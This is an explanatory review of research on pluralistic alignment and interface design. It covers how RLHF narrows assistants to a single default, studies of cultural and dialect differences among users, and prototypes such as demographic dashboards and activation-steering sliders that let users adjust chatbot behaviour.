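# Designing human-AI interaction for users with different experiences and values

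## Why one default assistant does not suit everyone

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a large language model, a program that has learned to predict how text continues and that a company has then trained further to answer people's requests. Its default behaviour is how it answers when a user has not changed any settings or asked for a particular style. Companies usually train towards one default for everybody, although users differ in language, culture, needs and values. Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people with different values and perspectives, instead of an average person. Part of that work belongs to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and involves finding out which settings, displays and feedback tools would let one system serve many kinds of user.

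Two women, Ana and Ruth, might ask an assistant the same question: "My mother is 84 and can't manage alone any more. Should she move in with me?" They hold different views about family care, and neither is mistaken. Ana believes that children owe their parents care at home, so a useful answer would help her arrange it. Ruth believes that she and her mother should each keep a life of their own, so a useful answer would start with paid help or a sheltered flat nearby.

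Ana and Ruth differ in their values, meaning what each considers important on reflection, and in their experience. Ruth nursed her father through dementia and knows what the nights are like. Ana has never done anything similar, and she writes to the assistant in her second language. Experience can change what a person needs to hear without changing what she cares about. Ana could hold the same view of family duty and still need to know how lifting an adult affects the back. The PANDORA Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2026), for a meeting on pluralism in language technology, also traces disagreement among people who rate AI answers partly to language background and lived experience.

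A preference is only what a person chooses or rates higher among alternatives. If both women were offered one reply that praises their devotion and another that raises the question of who will get up at three in the morning, both might pick the praise, though a month later either might wish she had read the other reply.

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, tried to measure the gap between what advice seekers want now and what would help them make progress. People with experience of giving advice ranked replies once by each standard. In a study with 159 raters, a model that the researchers had retrained to vary its approach ranked higher than the ordinary version on longer-term help and about the same on immediate preference. This suggests that the two rankings can differ. However, the raters also saw more potential for harm in the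 retrained model, and they were guessing about strangers, so the result is far from showing that anyone's life went better.

The same study shows how uniform the default has become. Kumar and colleagues gave 1,280 personal situations from the forum site Reddit to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of late 2025. Depending on the model, between 91.3% and 99.8% of the replies were of one supportive, reassuring type, compared with 46.2% of the human replies that the forum's users had favoured. Another AI model sorted the replies, and using a different one changed the size of the gap but not its direction. Training a model on the human replies restored variety, but support often turned into indulgence and challenge into cynicism, and raters preferred the uniform model, so variety alone is not what Ana and Ruth are missing.

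### How ratings become a single default

The uniformity comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company starts with a base model, which has only learned to continue text and so reproduces, very roughly, the mixture of things people write. The company then pays people to judge answers. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes the screen that OpenAI built for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. A rater ranked between four and nine answers to one prompt, and OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs of a better and a worse answer. A second model, the reward model, learns from such pairs to predict the score that raters would give any answer. The company then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the base model.

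The raters may not resemble the users, and they are not entirely free to apply their own values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that project managers and paying clients often decide which values the labels should reflect.

Even a perfectly representative panel would leave a problem, which lies in the last step. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard formula. After ideal training, the probability of an answer is proportional to

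(probability under the base model) × exp(β × reward),

where β is larger the more weakly the penalty ties the assistant to its base model. Suppose that 55 of every 100 raters prefer the answer "yes, take her in" to the answer "no, find her a place nearby", and that the base model gives each answer half the time. The usual method of scoring such votes yields a reward gap of about 0.2, the logarithm of 55/45. With β at 1, the trained assistant gives the majority's answer 55% of the time. With β at 10 the figure is 88%, and at 20 it is 98%. The values of β are only for illustration, but a slight majority among raters can become a near-certainty in the product by exactly this route.

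In *Position*, a roadmap for research on pluralistic alignment, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) criticize RLHF for fitting models to the "average" human preference and treating variation among people as noise. If anything, "average" understates the problem, because it suggests a compromise. In the example above, the 45 dissenting raters shrink the reward gap, but optimization then amplifies whatever gap is left. So unless Ruth says more about herself, she hardly ever gets her answer, rather than getting it 45% of the time.

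### What researchers have measured

Sorensen and colleagues also gave multinational survey questions and a 120-item personality test to base models from the LLaMA, Gemma and GPT-3 families, and to versions of the same models that had received extra training. They compared the distribution of the models' answers with that of people's answers using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For Gemma 7B, the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 before the extra training to 0.51 after it, and the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance also rose in nearly every other comparison, and the models with extra training concentrated on fewer answers. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality test, where it was unclear whether one of the two available versions had been trained from the other.

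Few people now use the models behind that result, but the pattern continued in the next generation. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on seven datasets, and the instruction-trained version was further from the target spread in 20 of 21 cases. The exception was Llama on a task about drawing from an urn. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), by a different team, found more mixed results for the open model OLMo 2. Further training moved it closer to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, but away from two other collections of survey answers. The direction of the change may therefore depend on whose views the training data resemble.

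Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) offer evidence for a more generous reading of the narrowing. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, they sampled five answers to each of 434 contested questions from Llama 2, before and after training. The base model mostly answered yes or no and varied between attempts. The trained model gave much the same long answer each time, but that answer usually presented both sides. This suggests that training moved some of the variety into each answer, and that most of what it removed was unhelpful. Ruth would be better off with such an answer than with a flat "take her in". However, questions like whether the gender pay gap is a myth are an easy test, because a summary of the debate answers them well, while someone deciding whether to take in her mother wants advice.

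A narrow default would do less damage if users could reliably override it. Dierking and colleagues describe an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products but switches when it learns that the user is vegan. They tested whether models keep this ability after training. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas with two defensible actions, such as an individualist and a collectivist one, always to choose the same side. The models soon favored that side by default. With more training, they also failed to take the other side when explicitly told to, including on topics absent from the training.

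Mostly, the models could no longer identify which action matched the requested view. When the researchers retrained Llama only on questions about which action matched a view, its success at following either side rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default largely stayed the same. Companies do not train on one-sided data like this, so the experiment does not show how actual products behave. It does separate a lopsided default from an inability to leave that default. Users would find these two faults hard to tell apart, but only the second makes a settings menu useless.

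### Three forms of pluralism

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three aims an assistant could pursue instead for Ana and Ruth, and later work has largely kept their terms.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. A model with this property presents the whole range of reasonable answers, where "reasonable" means that there is some evidence for the answer or a good part of the population would agree with it. Ana and Ruth would receive the same reply, which would give the case for a shared home, paid help, a flat nearby and a care home. The interface needs enough space for these options and a way to compare them without reading an essay. One possible layout is a multi-persona interface, which shows several distinct voices side by side. The interface should also show how much support each answer has,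 since otherwise a fringe view and a common one look equally well supported. Whatever the layout, someone still has to decide which answers count as reasonable.

Under steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from a chosen perspective. When Ruth says that independence matters most to her, the model bases its advice on that. She needs a way to state this preference, either in words or through a control. (Some prototypes use activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal numbers while it runs.) She also needs to see later which perspective is in use, or she may mistake advice shaped by her own choice for neutral advice. If the control offers only broad labels, such as nationality or religion, the model will probably give stereotyped answers, because it cannot infer views like Ana's view of her mother from those labels.

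Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each answer as often as some population does. If 60% of a country favours taking parents in, so should 60% of the model's answers. This is an odd aim for private advice, because Ruth asks once and gets one sampled answer, quite possibly Ana's. It makes more sense for a researcher who wants to test a survey on a model before paying for respondents. An interface for that purpose should name the population and show the percentages.

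The choice of population matters because a model can match the overall population while being wrong about the groups within it. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% choose an option and another in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall figure of 50%. The survey also sorts the 29 works that met its strictest criteria into 38 entries, of which 18 concern distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and only four Overton pluralism.

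### Where design comes in

Giving Ruth a place to state her view is customization, a change to the assistant's behaviour that the user makes deliberately. Personalization is broader and covers any way of fitting an assistant to an individual, including by inference. For example, the system might infer from Ruth's earlier chats that she guards her free time. Inference saves her effort, but it relies on what she has typed and chosen, which is more direct evidence of her preferences than of her values. She may also never learn that the system has inferred anything about her.

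Neither term means the same as pluralistic alignment, since a product could please Ruth and still offer nothing useful to Ana. Wu and Bodhwani note that predicting one user's wishes accurately does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population, and that matching a population does not guarantee a suitable answer for a particular user.

The design problem has had a modest place on the research agenda. The *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop*, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference on 14 December 2024, included interaction design among the topics on which it invited papers. The call for the second workshop, in the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop's *Pluralistic AI* (2026), again includes the topic, worded as "Designing human-AI interaction that reflects diverse user experiences and values". It is one line in a list on human-computer interaction that also covers privacy and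 building existing surveys of human values into AI design. The line comes with no method, no measure of success and no account of how experiences differ from values.

A brief this loose allows designs that only look pluralistic. In the workshop paper *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) called this "pluralistic value-washing", in which a system displays insignificant variety but still follows a single standard. An assistant would fit this description if it let Ruth choose a cheerful or a dry tone but told her to take in her mother regardless of which tone she chose.

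Shi describes more exactly where an interface can act, at least while a company is collecting feedback. The system samples some of the model's outputs, transforms them into a form that people can understand, and shows them on an interactive display. The rater explores and compares them, then gives feedback, which becomes training data. Ruth's view can be lost at any stage. If every sampled answer recommends moving in together, no rater can vote for anything else. If the answers are long and shown as plain text, a rater may miss the sentence that matters. DxHF, one of the interfaces that Shi analyses, addresses this by splitting two answers into separate claims and linking the claims that correspond. But the rater still makes a single choice between the two answers, which records which one they preferred but not why. The choice of raters also matters, and the Community Alignment dataset, with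 raters from five countries, is one attempt to widen that group.

Shi's model covers the process only until feedback goes into training. People can also adjust the finished assistant as they use it, through written instructions, a stored memory, a menu of personalities or a slider. Ziems and colleagues observe that end users have little say in how companies build these systems, and count memory features among the few means of influence users have. A better rating screen changes the default for everyone, including the many people who never open a settings page, but the training process still tends to favor one kind of answer. Controls in the finished assistant can give Ana and Ruth different answers, provided that they find the controls, can say what they want, and are using a model that can still comply after training.

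## How different groups fare with the same assistant

Many people never change a setting, so how well an assistant serves them depends on how well its defaults fit them. Researchers usually study this by comparing groups, such as people in two countries or speakers of different dialects. These comparisons can show that a default serves one group worse than another, but they are a poor guide to what a particular member wants, because people within a group often differ from each other more than the group averages do.

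### Preferences that ratings cannot reveal

PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records how 1,500 people compared replies from 21 language models, mainly in conversations about values. It links each choice to the person who made it. About 99% of its 27,172 comparisons are in English.

A team at Meta later built a larger and more international dataset, Community Alignment (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). They first checked whether the replies that raters usually see differ enough to reveal what people want. They surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a pool of 60, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose the best of four replies. One was the default reply of Meta's model Llama 3.3. The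 team picked the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in between.

Most of the requests used one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. The researchers scored each choice 0 at the traditional or survival end, 0.5 in the middle and 1 at the opposite end, then averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, the averages centred on the middle and spread into every combination of values. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o place the replies on the scales. In English, almost all the models scored towards the secular-rational and self-expression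 ends. Only 41% of the human scores were at or above the models' lowest scores on both scales.

The five countries differed little on these scales for everyday requests, and the variation was within each country. The same scales do separate countries in the World Values Survey, which asks about God, abortion and national pride. An assistant that switched to a Brazilian average for a user in Brazil would hardly have suited that user better on these everyday requests.

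The 41% figure needs care because the main analysis leaves out every choice of the Llama default. People picked that reply 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, where picking at random would give 25%. The analysis excludes it because it usually leaned secular or self-expressive, which gave people two replies to choose from at that end of the scale. But the omission leaves little data on each person. About 14 of a participant's 20 requests concerned these scales, or roughly seven per scale, so an American who chose the default at the average rate would have about three choices left on each. Averages of three choices vary widely even among people with no settled leaning, so part of the spread is probably chance. The survey is better evidence that the models cluster together than that they serve 59% of people badly.

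The clustering matters for training because raters can choose only among the replies they are shown. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and some raters would want a reply that draws on faith. If every reply is secular, those raters can still favour a shorter or warmer one, but they cannot show that they wanted a religious one.

More ratings do not help when the replies being compared are equally secular. In the usual way of scoring ratings, a rater's choice depends on the difference between the rewards of two replies. Let f measure how religious a reply is, and let w be how much the rater wants that. Religion then contributes w × (f₁ − f₂) to the difference, which is zero for equally secular replies whatever the value of w. More ratings of such pairs would therefore improve the other estimates but not the estimate of w.

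Sets of replies often leave out some values. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies independently from one model, the set included a traditional reply only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. To test how this affects training, they used an AI judge to stand in for raters who always favour one value, and trained models on its choices among replies to PRISM's questions. With PRISM's original replies, the trained models matched the favoured value hardly better than the untrained ones, even though those replies came from 21 different models.

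As a simple remedy, the researchers asked a single model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets of replies that included a traditional one rose to 60%, and models trained on the new sets beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because the same judge chose the training replies and scored the results, these results show that models could now learn the preference, but not whether people would like the trained models.

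Community Alignment uses this method. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median participant held 26 conversations, against six in PRISM, so a developer has some chance of learning a person's preferences directly instead of guessing them from nationality. Participants also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. One rater liked a reply for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace", which is better evidence of the rater's values than the choice alone.

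The dataset has gaps on topics where values are likely to clash. Meta's instructions for generating the prepared questions excluded politics and mental, emotional and physical health, although participants could raise other subjects in their own questions. All participants also needed some English, even to rate replies in Hindi or Portuguese, and those over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call.

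### Writing suggestions in India and the United States

Autocomplete makes suggestions while the writer is still deciding what to say, whereas a chatbot user can reject a finished reply and ask for another. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, and the rest wrote unaided.

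Suggestions cut the average time Indian participants took to write a text by 35%, from 278 seconds to 180, and the average for Americans by 30%, from 232 seconds to 161. The difference between the two reductions could easily be due to chance.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans benefited more, because Indians relied on the tool more for a similar gain in speed. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions in a typical task and Americans 19%. When the researchers divided each writer's speed by the number of suggestions accepted, the result was lower for Indians. But that speed includes words typed by hand, so the result falls for anyone who accepts more suggestions, even if each one saves just as much time. Indians also edited suggestions in slightly more tasks (63.5% against 59.4%), but the gap is smaller than the sampling error of either figure. The evidence for an unequal gain in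 speed is therefore weak.

The evidence on style is stronger. The researchers represented each text's meaning and wording as a list of numbers, then used these to score how similar Indian and American texts were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity was 0.48 when nobody had suggestions and 0.54 when everybody did. To see how much each group's writing had shifted, they compared assisted writers from one country with unassisted writers from the other. Suggestions moved Indians towards the Americans' unaided style about twice as far as they moved Americans towards the Indians', though both effects were small.

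A simple classifier trained to identify a writer's country was right for 83% of leave requests written without AI suggestions and 60% of those written with them. These emails do not mention festivals or dishes that would reveal the writer's country, so the suggestions must have changed the phrasing as well as the subject matter. Corrected grammar does not explain the drop, since errors fell by about as much in the American texts.

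The texts written with the assistant lost cultural detail. One Indian participant who wrote unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. An assisted text on the same festival also mentioned lamps, but the rest was about family gatherings, gifts, and "happiness and warmth". An unaided account of biryani named the Malabar style and the pickle and chutney that go with it, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices". The model's first suggestion was always Christmas for a festival and pizza or sushi for a food.

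Pressing the Tab key to accept a suggestion shows that a writer wants to finish the sentence quickly, but it is weak evidence of whether they care how Diwali comes across. Someone like Ana, who writes in her second language, has more reason than most to take the quick option. A company that counted accepted suggestions would miss this and conclude from this experiment that Indians liked the tool better than Americans did.

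Indian defaults, such as suggesting Diwali to everyone in India, would be wrong for some users. Of the 24 Indians who wrote unaided, three chose Christmas as their favourite festival and 11 chose a public figure who was not Indian. Agarwal and colleagues propose asking users for samples of their own writing, which takes some effort from the user but avoids guessing their preferences from their country. The experiment cannot show which individuals the suggestions diverted, since nobody wrote the same text both with and without them. The participants were also few, and mostly university graduates on an English-language research platform, so other Indian writers may respond differently.

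### Does imitating a group serve it?

If a default pulls people towards a single style, one possible remedy is an assistant that talks the way its users do. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang in the United States. Each person watched two short videos and answered ten hard questions about each, such as what colour a woman's watch was. An agent using standard American English helped with one video, and an agent using the participant's own variety helped with the other.

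The agents were scripted. Participants saw only the opening of a suggested answer, for example "Yes! I would lean it's" or "Yasss queen! I would lean it's", and decided whether to use the agent's answer or work out their own. Because the answer was hidden, they could judge the agent only by its style. The statistics cover the 399 and 406 people who recognized the agent's intended style.

The agent that imitated African American English fared worse on most measures among people who speak it. About 70% preferred the standard agent. They also trusted it more and found it more satisfying and less frustrating, though these differences were small. They used the standard agent's answers 72% of the time and the other agent's 68% of the time, a difference of about a third of a question out of ten. The agent that spoke like them did not feel more like a social presence.

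Speakers of queer slang split almost evenly over which agent they preferred, and trusted the two equally. The slang agent gave them a stronger sense of dealing with someone, but frustrated them more. The paper's abstract reports that both groups relied more on the standard English agent, but for queer slang speakers the difference was 71% to 69%, which could easily be chance.

The comments suggest that the even split often reflected opposing views rather than indifference. One participant wrote "I enjoy being called diva!" while another thought the agent was mocking LGBT people, and an average of the two would describe neither. Participants also disagreed where the result was clearer. If a company gave every speaker of African American English the standard agent, it would follow the majority but overrule the 30%, about 120 people in this sample, who preferred the other agent. Some of them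 said it sounded like them or was more fun.

Some participants objected that the imitation was stereotyped or disrespectful, and one disliked the idea of an AI using such language when its programmer might not be Black. That objection is about who may speak for a community, so a better imitation would not necessarily resolve it. Others thought slang was out of place in a factual task, and might feel differently in a casual chat.

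The quality of the imitation limits what the experiment can prove. GPT-4 produced the queer slang by mimicking drag performers and other celebrities, and all ten of the agent's scripted phrases included it, as in "Hi diva" or "Hi henny". Other people had checked that the phrases sounded like the intended variety, but one participant remarked that nobody talks like that constantly. Participants never wrote to the agent in their own variety or asked it to use that variety. The results are therefore evidence against an assistant adopting a dialect uninvited, but they don't show how people would feel about one that did so on request.

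They also have no bearing on whether an assistant should understand the dialect, since a user can reasonably want an assistant to understand everything she writes and still answer in standard English. Basoah and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models had trouble interpreting African American English.

### Regions, countries and the people in them

Much larger samples do not remove the problem. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its assistant, Claude, to be interviewed by Claude. Over one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude then sorted each person's hopes into one main category and their worries into every category that applied.

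Respondents in East Asia were the most likely to want help with personal transformation (19%, against 14% overall) and financial independence (15%, against 10%). Some linked money to family duty, including a Korean user who wanted to provide for their parents' retirement. In Western Europe, 17% of respondents worried about surveillance and privacy, compared with 7% in East Asia.

These differences would still mislead a designer who used them as user profiles. Personal transformation was more popular in East Asia than anywhere else, but four in five respondents there mainly wanted something different. Sorting users into groups also hides conflicts within a single person. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it, so a product designed only to provide that support would add to their worry. Every participant already used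 Claude and had agreed to talk about it. The roughly 2,000 respondents from sub-Saharan Africa in particular may be unusually keen early adopters, which would help explain why they were more positive about AI than respondents from any other region.

*From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries about using chatbots for emotional support. The share who had done so ranged from about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands to 59% in Britain. Among those users, however, country accounted for only 4% to 6% of the variation in how they rated the benefits, their trust and their use, after the analysis adjusted for age, religion, social status and similar traits. The paper attributes most of the remaining variation to those traits, but the small effect of country does not establish this, because people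 of the same age, religion and social status can also disagree.

Instead of inferring what people want, designers can ask them about particular cases. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 researchers from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities, all of whom used language models in their work. For two weeks, the participants kept a diary of moments when a model's response did not fit the situation. They then met in four workshops, grouped by similar discipline, to work out which values had been at stake and what they would like to be able to do about such responses.

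The diaries mostly recorded unexpected answers, failed tasks and social missteps, and participants identified values behind them, such as research integrity and sustainability. With about three people each, the workshops were too small to separate differences between disciplines from differences between individuals. They were better suited to finding out what people would do with more control. Participants imagined sliders and maps for understanding and adjusting a model's behaviour. They also considered deliberately not using the model for some of their work, an option that choosing a style or dialect would not give them.

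## Prototypes that let users steer the model

The sliders that the diary-keeping researchers imagined already exist as research prototypes. One lets users adjust the model's assumptions about who they are, and others let them adjust what it recommends or how it talks. None has a control for a value such as independence, which matters to Ruth.

### Correcting the model's picture of the user

A chatbot's answers can depend on what the model infers about the user, even when the user has said nothing about themselves. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a prototype that displays the model's assumptions about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. It runs on the open model Llama 2 Chat because the method needs access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while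 processing text.

To find the assumptions in those numbers, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 make up 13,900 conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or status. They ended each conversation with an unfinished remark by the chatbot, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the model's activations at the last word (5,120 numbers per layer). They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of these numbers, to distinguish adolescents, for example, from everybody else. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on invented conversations that had not been used to train them.

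TalkTuner shows the chatbot's leading guess for each of four user characteristics beside the chat, with a percentage for confidence. All four start as "unknown". The user can pin a guess, for instance by setting "male" to 100%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. Pinning adds a direction, taken from a second set of probes, to the model's activations. Given answers produced under opposite settings, GPT-4 correctly matched them to their settings for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the characteristic. Some of the differences were disturbing. A question about getting to Hawaii first produced both direct and connecting flights, but with socioeconomic status set to low, the chatbot said that no direct flights were available.

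Nineteen people tried three versions of the interface while planning a party outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. The first was an ordinary chat window, the second added the display, and the third also added the controls. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. (The researchers did not ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so nobody could check that guess.) All 19 participants were adults with degrees, so labelling everyone a college-educated adult and guessing gender at random would have been more accurate, at about 83%, provided that nobody was over 64. Accuracy was also lower for women, at 58.6% over all turns, compared with 70.4% for men.

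Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the guesses, and seven worried about privacy, including the use of the guesses for advertising. Participants still wanted the dashboard, rating their wish to see the guesses at 6.11 and their wish to use the controls at 6.00 on average, on a seven-point scale. One participant reasoned that if the model was going to make assumptions anyway, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

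Nearly half the participants used the controls to uncover biased answers. A ten-day itinerary for the Maldives shrank to eight days when a user set his socioeconomic status to low. One woman got better answers after pinning her gender to male, and said that this made her sad. Another, after telling the chatbot she was a girl, asked why it had not suggested hiking. The first wanted fuller answers and the second wanted hiking suggestions, but TalkTuner only let them change demographic labels, so the first had to misdescribe herself. Correcting a wrong label is useful, but the comparisons of countries and dialects showed that even a correct label is weak evidence of what a particular person wants.

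### A slider from budget to luxury

Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, let people adjust a preference directly. Like TalkTuner, their prototype uses activation steering, which they write as

h ← h + d·v

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the model, and the arrow means the sum on the right replaces h. The steering vector v, a list of the same length, represents the direction in which the activations differ between text that suits lovers of luxury and text that suits people on a budget. The size of d sets how far the activations move along that direction, and its sign sets which way.

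If h had only three numbers, (0.5, 1.2, −0.3), and v were (0.1, 0, −0.2), setting d to 10 would change h to (1.5, 1.2, −2.3). Setting d to −10 would change it to (−0.5, 1.2, 1.7). The model's later layers use the altered numbers, so the reply changes even though the question and the model's weights stay the same. When a user asks "Where should I eat dinner?", the chatbot answers without steering if the slider is at 0, suggests casual chain restaurants at −100, and suggests Michelin-starred ones at +100.

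To obtain the steering vector v, the researchers had GPT-4o write 50 to 80 sample recommendations for each end of the scale, trained a probe to separate the two sets, and used the probe's weights as v. For convenience, users see a scale from −100 to +100. The scale maps to values of d between roughly −30 and 30, because the model in the study, Gemma 2 9B, writes noticeably worse outside that range.

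A typed request still affects the output after the user has steered the model. Bo and colleagues imagine a woman on a low income who writes "I want to treat myself!" and gets a restaurant she cannot afford. If she moves the slider towards budget, the same request should bring up the nicer restaurants within her price range. In a modest way, this lets a lasting concern temper a momentary wish, although the concern here is how much money she has rather than a taste or a value.

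The team built three interfaces around the same formula. In the first, the user can move a slider at any time. The second calibrates d before the chat starts. Over two or three rounds, the user chooses between two answers produced with different values of d, and the values move towards her choice. The third has no control for the user to set, and instead infers from a message like "too expensive" that d should move towards budget. This is personalization by inference, whereas the slider is customization.

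Fourteen people from the United States and Canada did one task with each interface and one with a chatbot without steering, such as choosing gifts or planning a holiday. They first rated their preferences from 1 to 10. To estimate which preference each reply expressed, the researchers compared it with Yelp reviews of, for example, cheap and expensive places. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean the replies followed people's stated preferences perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

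| Interface | User's control | How readily the setting adapts | Correlation with stated preference | Participants who rated it highest for future use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | Written requests | No setting | 0.11 | 0 |
| Slider | High | Medium | 0.46 | 6 |
| Calibration | Medium | Low | 0.59 | 3 |
| Background learning | Low | High | 0.26 | 5 |

Calibration seems to work best, but probably not because of the calibrated setting, whose correlation with what the replies expressed was only 0.04. One participant's calibration ended at −75, far towards budget, and the participant had to keep asking for "reputable or designer options". The replies may have matched people's preferences partly because people typed corrections. The analysis also counts several turns from each conversation as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than a sample of 14 people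 justifies. The comparison chatbot gave no help with writing prompts, which Bo and colleagues acknowledge is a weak baseline.

The participants differed in how much control they wanted. On average, they rated none of the three steered interfaces reliably higher than plain prompting for satisfaction, sense of control or likelihood of use, but each participant gave top marks to one of the three. Some liked the slider because it put them in charge, while others preferred to talk and let the system work out what they wanted. One felt judged when the background learner displayed a preference she had not meant to express. Another distrusted the slider because she and the AI might define a word like "luxury" differently, and thought choosing between examples avoided this problem.

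The preferences in the study were all matters of taste or circumstance: cost, cuisine, touristy or hipster places, and activities for children or adults. Bo and colleagues chose them because the stakes were low. They did not test value alignment, which they describe as a more critical area.

### Eight sliders for personality

Sliders can work through the prompt, without access to a model's activations. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put eight sliders next to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1. Each slider had five positions, and with every message the system added the current positions to the prompt, along with a description of the behaviour each position called for. The sliders' dimensions came from earlier research on GPT-3: decency, profoundness, instability, vibrancy, engagement, neuroticism, serviceability (roughly, helpfulness) and subservience.

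Sixty people each held three six-turn conversations. The "informational" one was about stress before a deadline, the "emotional" one was about a nightmare in which a giant talking sandwich chased them, and the "appraisal" one was about leading a difficult team. Participants set all eight sliders at the start and could then change one slider after each turn.

The researchers grouped similar settings statistically and used ChatGPT to draft names for the groups. For the nightmare, 58% of participants ended with a "highly capable supportive partner", high on helpfulness, profoundness, engagement and decency. For the team problem, 58% ended with a "stable reliable helper", high only on helpfulness and decency. For the stress task, about 47% ended with a lively, warm and profound partner, and 38% with a calm assistant that was low on most dimensions except helpfulness. A single default for that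 task would have suited only one of these groups. But each task had only one scenario, and the "informational" one was about feeling overwhelmed, so the differences may be due more to these particular stories than to the kinds of task.

Users also changed the settings during the conversations. In the stress task, most of those who began with an engaging "guide" moved to the livelier partner. People changed neuroticism, instability and subservience most, and mostly left engagement and decency unchanged. In the nightmare task, 63% adjusted their settings back and forth in response to the replies, while in the team task the largest group, 48%, kept theirs fairly steady. The paper contradicts itself about the stress task, classing 63% of people as active explorers in its results but describing most of them as steady in its discussion. Curiosity may explain some of the changes, since the sliders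 were new and in plain view.

Participants' average trust in automated agents generally was 3.57 before they used the chatbot, and their average trust in this chatbot was 3.85 afterwards. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues attribute the rise to the chatbot's competence and human-like warmth, but people might well trust a helpful chatbot they have just used more than automation in general. No control group used the same chatbot without sliders, so the study cannot show that the sliders affected trust.

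Most of the eight dimensions concern the assistant's manner. Subservience comes closer to values because it affects whether the assistant will contradict its user. One participant found the chatbot so harsh in the team task that it was affecting how they saw their own ability to lead, so they prioritized vibrancy, decency and subservience. The slider positions alone don't show whether this removed needless rudeness or criticism that a new team leader needed to hear.

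### Can people foresee what a setting will do?

Control is less useful if users cannot predict its effects. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would support someone through difficult times, and to predict how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and honesty. The researchers compared these predictions with scores they calculated from the model's activations after it processed the instructions.

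Participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. People expected more empathy, encouragement, honesty and humour than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy and seriousness. Their guesses had some basis, since for every trait, those who predicted more of it also tended to get higher scores. Part of the gap may come from the scales. A full score stood for the most extreme instructions the researchers could generate, which is probably not what a participant meant by giving honesty nine out of ten. The scores were also forecasts of the chatbot's behaviour, not ratings of what it wrote.

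About half the participants saw their chatbot's scores in a colourful circular chart before chatting. They rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but they revised their instructions no more often than the other group, ended up with similar chatbots, and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. They reported more trust at the end (5.60 versus 5.13 out of 7), but their trust had not grown significantly more than the other group's over the session. A display like this could reassure people without helping them choose.

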